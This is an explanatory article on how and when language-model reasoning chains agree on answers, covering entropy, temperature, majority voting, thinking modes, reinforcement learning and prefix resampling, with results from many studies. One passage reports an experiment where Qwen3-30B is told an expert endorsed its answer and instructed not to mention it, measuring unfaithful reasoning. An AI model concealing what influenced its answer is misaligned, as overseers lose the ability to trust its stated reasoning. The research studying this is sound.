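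### Certainty and truth

Entropy depends only on how often each answer appears, so it is zero whenever all 40 chains give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Yu and colleagues found 7,485 responses to questions on which all eight of a model's samples agreed, and 243 of those responses were wrong.

Falling entropy during a chain also doesn't mean that the model is getting closer to the truth. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. A question has one right and one wrong answer, each with probability 0.5. The model then writes one of two equally likely tokens. The right answer's probability rises to 0.9 after one token and falls to 0.1 after the other, so entropy falls in both cases.

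Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits in both cases, so the model always becomes more certain. But the average probability of the right answer is still 0.5, since (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. Its average log-probability, a common measure of support for an answer, actually falls:

½ · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ · log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.74 bits

The logarithm depends on ratios, so it changes more in a fivefold fall from 0.5 to 0.1 than in a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than twofold.

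If these are probabilities of the chain's final answer, their average stays at 0.5 because the starting value already averages over every way the chain could continue. Each new token narrows the possible continuations, raising the probability in some chains and lowering it in others, and these changes cancel on average. The average probability of a forced answer, however, can change. In the long multiplication, the probability of a correct forced answer can rise from almost zero to almost one in every chain.

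The same researchers measured how closely certainty is related to correctness. For each chain, they calculated the correlation between the entropy of the answer and the surprisal of the correct answer, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain. The table gives averages for some of their 16 models. The MATH problems were all algebra.

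| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction tuning | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before instruction tuning | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after instruction tuning | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually strengthened the link, but the distilled model had a strong positive correlation on GSM8K and a strong negative one on the harder MATH problems. The researchers suggest that the link breaks down when problems are too hard for a model. A fall in entropy may therefore be a good sign on one set of problems and a bad sign on another, even for the same model.

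Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, found a more consistent pattern on MATH. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the chains, and Guo measured Qwen3-8B's uncertainty over the tokens of the correct answer as it read each step. This uncertainty fell steadily in chains that ended correctly, but stayed flat, rose or fell less in chains that ended wrongly. The method needs the correct answer in advance, and like the small model that read Claude's chains, Qwen3-8B can only show how informative the text is to a reader.

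Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tried to find out which steps the answer depends on. They used a language model to identify the steps that logically support the answer. They then split the mutual information between the whole chain and the answer into the part those steps provide and the part the other steps add beyond that. They define the answer's unfaithfulness as the second part's share of the total.

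To test the measure, Qwen3-30B was told that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed not to mention this. Unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set of mathematics problems. Across five models, answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to have higher entropy, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. But unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct.

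## When answers change from one chain to another

A model may give the same answer in all 40 chains under one setting and several different answers under another. The spread of answers depends on the temperature, the question and its format, the model's training and how long the model reasons. When researchers vary one of these factors and keep the rest the same, they can tell what changed the spread. Comparisons between models or benchmarks are weaker evidence, because several factors change at once.

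### Temperature

Temperature is the easiest condition to control. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised it in steps of 0.1 while a range of models answered mathematics questions. As the temperature rose, single chains became less accurate, but votes became more accurate if they included enough chains for accuracy to level off. These votes were often most accurate at a temperature near 1.0.

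A large vote returns the most common answer, so these votes could improve only if the most common answer changed on some questions. Li and colleagues conclude that temperature changes the distribution of answers as well as making each sample more random.

The egg problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a single token decides which of the three chains the model writes. At temperature 1, the chain that leads to $14 has probability 0.4 and the two that lead to $18 have probability 0.3 each.

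| Temperature | Share of $14 | Share of $18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Lowering the temperature favours the most probable chain, but $18 leads because two less probable chains both reach it. The majority answer switches to $14 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.25, and drawing more samples below that point will not change it back to $18.

At high temperatures, the leading answer tends to have a smaller lead, so identifying it by vote takes more chains. With fewer chains, the best temperature was lower. Temperature also mattered more for some models than for others. With 40 chains per GSM8K question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 72.2% on average across ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and 78.6% at the best one, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 95.4% on average and 96.2% at its best.

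Li and colleagues used these findings to adjust the temperature during sampling. Their method draws five chains and measures the gap between the shares of the top two answers. It lowers the temperature if the gap is small and raises it if the gap is large. The method increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average from 72.2% to 74.1%, but most gains were under two points.

### Difficulty, answer format and option order

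Harder questions often produce more varied answers, but the evidence is correlational. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, sampled a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The average entropy of its answers was 1.36 on AMC 2023, with a limit of 1,700 tokens per reply, and 3.66 on the harder AIME 2025, with a limit of 1,800. The limits may explain part of the difference, because a reply that reached its limit had to give an answer at once, which probably happened more often on the harder problems.

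A model's sampled answers can also agree on questions it often gets wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The participants sampled each question 50 times at temperature 1. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89%, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time.

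Answer format may be part of the reason. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, while AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Average agreement ranged from 76% to 89% on GPQA-Diamond and from 39% to 61% on AIME, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would produce some of this gap. Fifty random guesses give an average agreement of about 32% with four options and less than 4% with a thousand.

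The two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the same mathematics questions in three formats to see how often a model wrote out its reasoning. The same approach would work for measuring how often chains agree on an answer.

The effect of option order is easier to test. If a model picks option B out of four 90% of the time, regardless of B's content, about 90% of its samples will agree even though it has no information about which answer is correct. Shuffling the options before each sample and counting votes by content instead of letter will give each option about a quarter of the votes.

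Ding ran a control with shuffled options and found that position accounts for part of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond. Althoubi reports that majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, where guessing would score 25%. This is controlled evidence because only the order of the options changed. The fall is surprisingly large, since a model that knows some of the science should keep much of its accuracy when the options move. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the fall.

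### The same model with thinking on and off

Asking a model for a reasoning chain has had mixed effects on agreement between its answers. Li and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt widened the gap between the top two answers. In Ding's data, adding such a prompt barely changed agreement for GPT-4.1 mini, which went from 80% to 79% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58% to 61% on AIME. The accuracy of single samples rose by about seven points on both. The comparison uses one model and the same questions, but the participants wrote their own prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini may have written out its reasoning even when not asked to.

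Models trained to reason at length are harder to compare with others because they usually differ in size and training data too. Althoubi avoided this problem by comparing Qwen3 with itself, since it can answer with its thinking mode on or off using the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Althoubi tested the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 models that always think and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. These eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately, each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times at temperature 0.6, giving 74,944 samples.

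The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose six of eight answers to the egg problem are wrong: three are $14, two are $26 and one is $10. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 8/30, or about 0.27. If five are $14 and one is $26, the index is 20/30, or about 0.67. It is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same.

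Althoubi averaged the index over problems with at least two wrong answers. The average was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. Each cell in the table gives the value with thinking off, then on. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Different answers given, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 522 → 339 |
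| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 292 → 143 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 106 → 67 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 4 → 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 10 → 10 |

The last column is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers even if its mistakes are as scattered as before.

If thinking mode had no effect, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights and the same five sets of problems. Six of the ten differences were individually large enough to rule out zero at the 95% level.

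The difference in accuracy could also have distorted the comparison. With thinking on, the 8B model made two or more mistakes on only 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 when it was off, and those 25 may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two mistakes in each mode. One comparison had too few problems left, but the index rose in the other nine, by about as much as before. For the 8B model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.374 to 0.457 across 21 shared problems.

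Althoubi also argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the result, because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. That doesn't quite follow, since thinking could strengthen or weaken such a preference. The rise on the mathematics benchmarks is better evidence against this explanation, because their questions aren't multiple-choice.

The errors may be concentrated because long thinking corrects random slips and leaves mostly mistakes that the model makes every time, but the experiment didn't test this. Althoubi's experiment compared longer and shorter written reasoning, because the 8B model still wrote out reasoning with thinking off. It averaged 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with thinking off and 5,251 with it on. On AIME the averages were 5,005 and 16,058. The result therefore can't show whether an answer was settled before the written reasoning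 began.

The other models fit the pattern less closely. On MATH-500, each of the four thinking models had a higher collision index than all four non-thinking ones. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, this held for 14 of the 16 pairings of a thinking model with a non-thinking one. These comparisons include different model families, so they show only a correlation.

### Why voting helped both modes

Voting depends on wrong answers differing from each other, so it should work less well if they coincide more often. But on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about the same share of single-sample errors for the four thinking models (25.0%) as for the four others (24.9%). The thinking models gained fewer points on average, 1.1 compared with 3.5, because they had far fewer errors to correct.

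Althoubi explains this by two opposing effects. If six of eight samples are right, a single sample is right 75% of the time, but the vote is always right, even if the two wrong answers match. If only three are right, a single sample is right 37.5% of the time. The vote is still right if the five wrong answers split two, two and one, but if four of them are the same, it is wrong and does worse than a single sample. This is more likely when errors are concentrated on the same answer.

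With thinking on, voting is less likely to pick the right answer when fewer than half of the samples are correct, but fewer problems fall into this group. Their share fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with thinking on. For the 8B model, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond.

The evidence that concentration loses votes is much weaker than the evidence for the second effect. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote returned the right answer 9.8% of the time for thinking models and 14.4% for other models. This difference could be due to chance, because the thinking models had few problems of this kind.

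The close match between 25.0% and 24.9% is also partly luck, since it depends on the first sample for each problem. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, the first sample was right 94.8% of the time and the vote 96.4%, so voting removed 31% of the errors. Compared with the average accuracy across all eight samples, 95.7%, voting removed only about 16%. With thinking off, voting removed 32% by either measure.

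Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes from samples that seemed more reliable, based on signals such as their length or the model's confidence in its answer tokens. None of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model beat the plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could make little difference to accuracy.

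### Skipping the thinking stage

Ma and colleagues made models that normally think at length skip their thinking. They filled in the thinking stage with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, then let the model continue from there. They call this method NoThinking and tested it mainly on the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, using seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal proof.

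Without a token limit, NoThinking used two to five times fewer tokens than normal thinking. It matched normal thinking on the two proof benchmarks, but with a single sample it was less accurate on most of the others. With a tight limit, it was more accurate than normal thinking. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, it scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% for normal thinking, which often ran out of tokens before reaching a solution.

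Because the replies are short, a user can generate many at once and still get an answer quickly. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems, a vote among NoThinking replies, weighted by the model's confidence, scored 55.8%. A single reply with full thinking scored 54.1% and took about nine times as long, measured by the length of the longest reply. That comparison sets several samples against one. When both methods used a plain majority vote and the same token limit, the results were close:

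| Benchmark and token limit | Normal thinking (%) | NoThinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 tokens | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 tokens | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 tokens | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 tokens | 59.1 | 55.5 |

Each year's AIME benchmark has 30 problems, 15 from each of that year's two contests, so the difference in each of the first two rows is one problem.

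The spread of answers didn't consistently change either. In six comparisons of answer entropy at similar token limits, thinking had the higher average in three and NoThinking in the other three. This doesn't contradict Althoubi, who looked only at wrong answers and gave the models enough tokens to finish most of their chains. In Ma and colleagues' study, the limit cut many thinking chains short, and forcing a model to guess from an unfinished chain adds variety to the answers.

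NoThinking doesn't remove the chain. In one example, the prompt asked for the answer to a logarithm problem "directly without any thinking process", but the model still restated the equations, recalled the rule for the logarithm of a power and applied it to each equation. Its reply was 373 tokens long, compared with 6,099 with thinking. The study shows that a model can often skip the long search before it writes its solution, but doesn't show that written steps are unnecessary.

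### Forcing the model to think longer

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened models' thinking by replacing the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", as many times as they wanted the model to continue. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

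They also measured how varied the answers became. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal thinking to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy started at 0.02. After moderate extra thinking, it was 0.12 and accuracy was 1.5 points higher. At about 16,000 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy had fallen below its starting level.

Ghosal and colleagues kept one chain for each question and sampled several answers after it, so their entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the chain is known, not the spread of votes over separate chains. That uncertainty is usually small, as it was here with normal thinking, but a chain that the researchers keep reopening may not end in a clear conclusion.

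Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain in accuracy is an illusion, caused by more varied answers and not by better reasoning. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve centred at a distance d from the best answer. The reward for an answer is another bell curve around the best one. If s² is the sum of the two curves' variances, the average reward is

exp(−d² / 2s²) / √(2πs²)

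For d = 3, this gives 0.004 when s is 1, 0.081 when s is 3 and 0.038 when s is 10. Widening the spread at first brings more answers close to the best one, but widening it further scatters them too far away.

The analogy is loose, because a mathematics answer that is nearly right gets no credit. It also fits the GSM8K result poorly. A model that is right 82% of the time has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so spreading its answers at random should lower accuracy from the start. The early rise in accuracy suggests some of the extra thinking corrected mistakes.

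The experiment kept the model and the questions the same, but every extra stretch of thinking came with an interruption, so the harm could come from the repeated "Wait" as much as from the length. With 16,000 tokens per question, forced thinking lowered GSM8K accuracy by 11.8 points, while dividing the tokens among separate chains and taking a vote raised it by 10.1.

### Reinforcement learning

Training can narrow a model's reasoning before anyone chooses a temperature or a thinking mode. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards it if correct. They compared each of two models trained on a stronger model's chains with a copy that had also undergone this reinforcement learning.

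The researchers took the first part of a correct solution to an AIME problem and had both versions continue it 128 times. Another language model grouped the continuations by meaning, so that a change of variable names or wording didn't count as a new idea. Across 200 such starting points, the version with reinforcement learning produced an average of 2.3 fewer groups for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 fewer for Gemma-3-12B. The share of continuations in the largest group rose by 3.3 and 7.0 percentage points, respectively.

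Both models in each pair began from the same checkpoint, so this is good evidence that the added training caused the narrowing. But Saha and colleagues counted the next ideas in a solution, and different ideas can lead to the same answer. *The Invisible Leash* measured final answers, which also became less varied after reinforcement learning.

Part of this narrowing is an improvement, because a better model should avoid bad steps. Saha and colleagues used mazes to separate avoiding bad steps from trying fewer good ones. They gave 500 mazes to two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained only on example solutions and the other also trained with reinforcement learning. The first solved 7.6% of them and the second 13.0%. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the first version's score rose to 62.6% and the second's only to 39.2%. The version with reinforcement learning hit fewer walls,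 but it apparently also tried fewer legal routes.

However, it was better at turning back at dead ends, where the average probability of reversing the last move rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. On mathematics problems, models trained with reinforcement learning also recovered more often after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step. A model that produces fewer different continuations therefore isn't necessarily committed to its first idea.

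Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. Ding repeated part of the GPT-4.1 study with fixed versions of the models and 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. Average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the majority answers of both were right 48% of the time. Ding notes that later stages of training can concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but does not identify what caused the difference in agreement here.

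### Smaller gains from voting

Newer models often gain little from self-consistency on older benchmarks. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, increasing the number of chains from one to 20 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy levelled off after about ten chains and fell slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% with three chains and 99.6% with 15. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of chains.

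These differences are tiny. The tests of Flash-Lite used 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. The study also used a second model to read the chains and choose the most consistent answer, which may give different results from a plain vote.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* attributes the decline in accuracy beyond 15 chains to noise from the extra samples. But in a plain vote, extra samples reduce noise. Accuracy can still fall if the leading answer is wrong on some questions, or if a model that reads 20 chains makes more mistakes than one that reads ten.

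A small gain in points can also mean a large reduction in errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.6 points removed four fifths of its mistakes. Althoubi's results on harder questions suggest that gains have shrunk more because of the benchmarks than because of the models. On AIME, taking eight samples instead of one added 9.2 points for the four thinking models and 4.7 for the other four. On GPQA-Diamond, the gains were 5.3 and 3.5 points.

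## When the answer becomes fixed within a chain

Unlike a vote, prefix resampling can show where in each chain the answer became fixed, because it estimates how likely each final answer is at every point in the chain.

### Prefix resampling step by step

1. Sample a chain and split it into steps, which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs.
2. Keep the question and the chain up to a chosen point, and delete the rest.
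3. Have the model write many new continuations from that point, each with fresh random draws and each running to a final answer.
4. Count how many continuations end in each answer.
5. Put back the next step of the original chain, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

Suppose a chain for the egg problem first works out that Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs. Of 50 continuations sampled from that point, 25 end in $18, and most of the others multiply the wrong number of eggs and end in $14. The next sentence in the original chain is "That leaves 9 eggs to sell." Of 50 continuations sampled after that sentence, 45 end in $18.

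The 0.5 is an average over everything the model might have written next, including that same sentence. The rise of 0.4 therefore compares the sentence with what the model would usually write there, not with leaving it out. With 50 continuations, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a rise of 0.4 is clear but a rise of 0.1 could be chance.

Continuations also need enough tokens to finish. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models about 1,000 tokens of further reasoning from each cut, and the success rate often jumped at a cut partway through the chain. Most of these jumps came where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit the limit. Bulut found only one of 178 problem-model combinations where the partial chain gave a large advantage that a fresh start with 4,096 tokens could not match. The partial chains did save work, since continuing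 the chain beat starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could compare the two at exactly the same total length.

### Single tokens that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how individual tokens affect the final answer. They took one greedy chain from GPT-3.5 for each question. At every position they listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by the model's probabilities. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

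One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the chain, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The model then wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from that point almost every continuation gave her name. Greedy decoding therefore returned the wrong answer, but a vote over fresh chains would probably have returned the right one. The answer became fixed within the chain when the model recalled a name, rather than through step-by-step reasoning.

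In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9, the correct answer, but then stated the result as 9.8. The first digit decided the outcome, and the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

A statistical test for abrupt shifts in the distribution of final answers found at least one in 63% of the chains for joining last letters, 43% for MMLU, 27% for GSM8K and none for tracking coin flips. Many of the shifts in MMLU and last letters came close to the end, where the model states its answer. A model that tracks every coin flip correctly will reach the same answer wherever its chain is cut, so the absence of shifts on that task doesn't mean that the model ignored its chain.

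### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied sentences rather than tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At every sentence they sampled 100 continuations. To measure a sentence's effect, they compared the continuations that followed it with those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead.

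Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that carried out a calculation. Under forced answering, however, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a plan can make a calculation almost certain to follow, so the calculation adds little to a forecast of where the chain will end. But the model can't state the result until it has done the calculation.

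One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. When forced to answer at that point, the model still answered incorrectly. About 20 sentences later, it got the decimal value, 419,430, and only then worked out that this number has 19 binary digits.

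### Measuring every step of 180 problems

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to three years of AIME, and sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all with thinking off. They also ran the smallest model with thinking on for three of the benchmarks. They split each response into steps at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations at every step.

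Let V(s) be the probability that a continuation from the text s reaches a chosen answer. This can be the correct answer or the one that the original response gave. The advantage of a step a is the change it makes:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

In the egg example, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is larger than 0.1 in either direction. Detecting a change that small by comparing neighbouring steps in pairs would take about 392 continuations per step. They instead assumed that V stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool the continuations on each side of a jump. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 continuations. A step passed the test if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could place it at exactly that step.

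To check the test's reliability, they split the continuations into two random halves. Of the steps that passed on one half, 97% to 99% also passed on the other, compared with 10% to 36% for the pair-by-pair method. The test is weak at recognising gradual change. In simulations where V rose evenly over five steps, it still singled out one step 81% of the time.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the smallest model with thinking off, and rarer still with thinking on. Almost every response to an AIME problem had at least one, but fewer responses did on easier benchmarks. It was hard to tell from a step's wording whether it was consequential. In one geometry problem, a suggestion to check the problem setup again changed nothing, while a similar suggestion to check the coordinates of point A exposed a sign error and raised V from 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick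 out the consequential steps from the text did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also sorted whole responses by how V changed, counting V as high at a step if at least 32 of the step's 50 continuations reached the answer. For the smallest model, V for the correct answer was high at every step, including the first, in 24% of responses with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. Among the models with thinking off, this share rose from 25% for the smallest to 39% for the largest.

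Wrong answers developed differently. The wrong answer was fixed from the start in only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses with thinking off, and in 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking off, V for the wrong answer usually jumped suddenly, often at the step that stated the answer. With thinking on, a gradual rise was more than twice as common as a sudden one.

A separate test shows that a prompt can fix an answer in advance. The smallest model, with thinking on, read 100 personal stories and judged whether the writer had been in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had a consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt said that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. With that hint, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

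### What "effectively solved" means

Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and larger model size help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", not because more responses recover midway, but their measurements support a narrower claim.

The first value of V comes from the prompt alone, so for the correct answer it equals that answer's share of the answer distribution. If 45 of 50 chains end correctly, V starts at 0.9, however much the chains contribute to the answer. In the long multiplication, V would start at 1.0 even though the model needs its written working to get the answer. The rise from 24% to 61% therefore shows that thinking made correct answers more reliable, but not that the model had those answers before it wrote anything.

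Du and colleagues themselves make a similar point when they compare advantage with other measures. A model may evaluate a logical expression correctly no matter where its chain is cut. No step then has any advantage, even though a step that works out part of the expression is necessary.

The comparison also leaves out the 19% of thinking responses that had more than 600 steps, which probably came mostly from hard problems. Even if none of them had a high V throughout, the figure with thinking on would be about 49%, still twice the figure with thinking off.

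The same interpretation applies to the figures for wrong answers. If only one chain in ten reaches a particular wrong answer, V for that answer starts at 0.1 and must rise to nearly 1 in the chain that ends there. V can be high from the start only if most chains make the same mistake, in which case a vote would return that mistake too. The rise to 12.4% fits Althoubi's finding that thinking concentrates errors, though it comes from one small model.

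### Forced answering at the same point

Forced answering at the same cut can separate an answer the model already has from one it will reliably work out.

| Continuations from the cut | Forced answers at the cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all end in $18 | $18 | The model can already give the answer |
| Nearly all end in $18 | Wrong or scattered | The model still has to work it out, but does so reliably |
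| Split between $18 and $14 | $18 | The model leans towards $18, but later text can change the result |
| Split between $18 and $14 | Wrong or scattered | The answer is still open |

Du and colleagues did not run this second test, so their 61% figure combines cases from the first two rows. The answers that Boppana and colleagues forced from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that cases in the first row are common on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond.

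In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave a different task to Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Du and colleagues ran with thinking on. In each puzzle, five items each take a different value, and several arrangements satisfy all the rules. When the model could not write any reasoning, its rate of valid answers fell by 86 percentage points, so it must have solved at least 86% of the puzzles with reasoning and at most 14% without it. For three other models, the rate fell by 57 to 74 points.

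Their study also shows how calculation can produce agreement. On puzzles with six valid solutions, each model's favourite solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with the 26% expected if it chose evenly. The favourite was often the solution that a simple search would reach first if it started with the item with the fewest possible values and tried them in the order listed. Reversing that order in both the list of values and the rules moved 42 to 49 percentage points of the answers to the solution that the search would then reach first. Hou and Tang don't claim that the models run this search internally. But if a model repeated the same procedure in every chain, it would reach the same answer each time, even if that answer didn't exist anywhere before the chain began.

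Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, divided stronger models' chains into ten parts and gave weaker models progressively more of each. At each cut, they compared forced answers with free continuations. On AIME, the answer had already appeared in the supplied text 94.5% of the time when a forced answer first became correct, whereas 88.1% of the time it had not yet appeared when a free continuation first became correct. Weaker models on AIME could therefore usually reach the answer by continuing a partial chain well before they could give it immediately.

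On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the models had already learned some of the material. In all these tests, the answering model had not written the chain and could sometimes have solved the problem without it, so the percentages may differ for a model that continues its own chain.

Forced answering is useful only if it prevents further calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies long arithmetic, discards any reply that continues the calculation instead of answering. It also distinguishes between the model being able to give the correct answer at some point and its forced answers staying correct at every later point.

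### How uncertainty falls on different tasks

*Think or Not?* (2025) used forced answering to track the entropy of QwQ-32B's answer through its reasoning chains. After each paragraph of a chain, the researchers added a prompt for the final answer and recorded the next-token probabilities.

Entropy fell quickly at the start of the chain on CommonsenseQA and smoothly on MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, it rose before falling. The researchers suggest that early steps on ProntoQA make the model less overconfident. If so, the model's initial answer was not yet settled, even if it looked confident. Chains that reached the correct answer tended to have lower entropy before the first paragraph, especially on the knowledge questions.

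In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the chain in only 32% of cases, not counting brief flips, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The tasks included choosing a tool, where answers almost never changed. For mathematics, the researchers recorded only the most probable next token, so a change between two numbers that begin with the same token would not count.

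*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looked only at chains that improved on the model's immediate answer. When the model settled on an answer depended more on the model than on the task. A Gemma 4 model settled 13% to 23% of the way through the chain, and GPT-OSS 20B settled 43% to 68% of the way through. Because the study excluded questions the model could answer correctly at once, settling early in these chains doesn't mean that the chain was unnecessary.

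### Stopping when the answer looks stable

If a model writes hundreds of tokens after its last change of answer, stopping it earlier would save computing time. But the last change can be identified only once the chain is complete, because an answer that has stayed the same for a while may still change.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested whether a chain can be stopped once its interim answers agree. The study forced an interim answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 chains that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had written for MATH-500. Stopping each chain at the first three matching answers that contained no word of doubt, such as "wait", gave 50.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% when the same chains ran to the end. On one problem, the model gave 37 as its interim answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

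Stricter rules did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 3,520 of them on two models and three mathematics benchmarks, varying how many answers had to match and when the checking began. They had set three standards in advance, ranging from losing at most 1 point of accuracy while saving 10% of tokens to losing at most 3.5 points while saving 30%. None of the rules met any of these standards.

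One stopping rule, which required 12 matching answers, saved 32% of tokens, but 216 of its stops returned an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In only 16 would it have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong.

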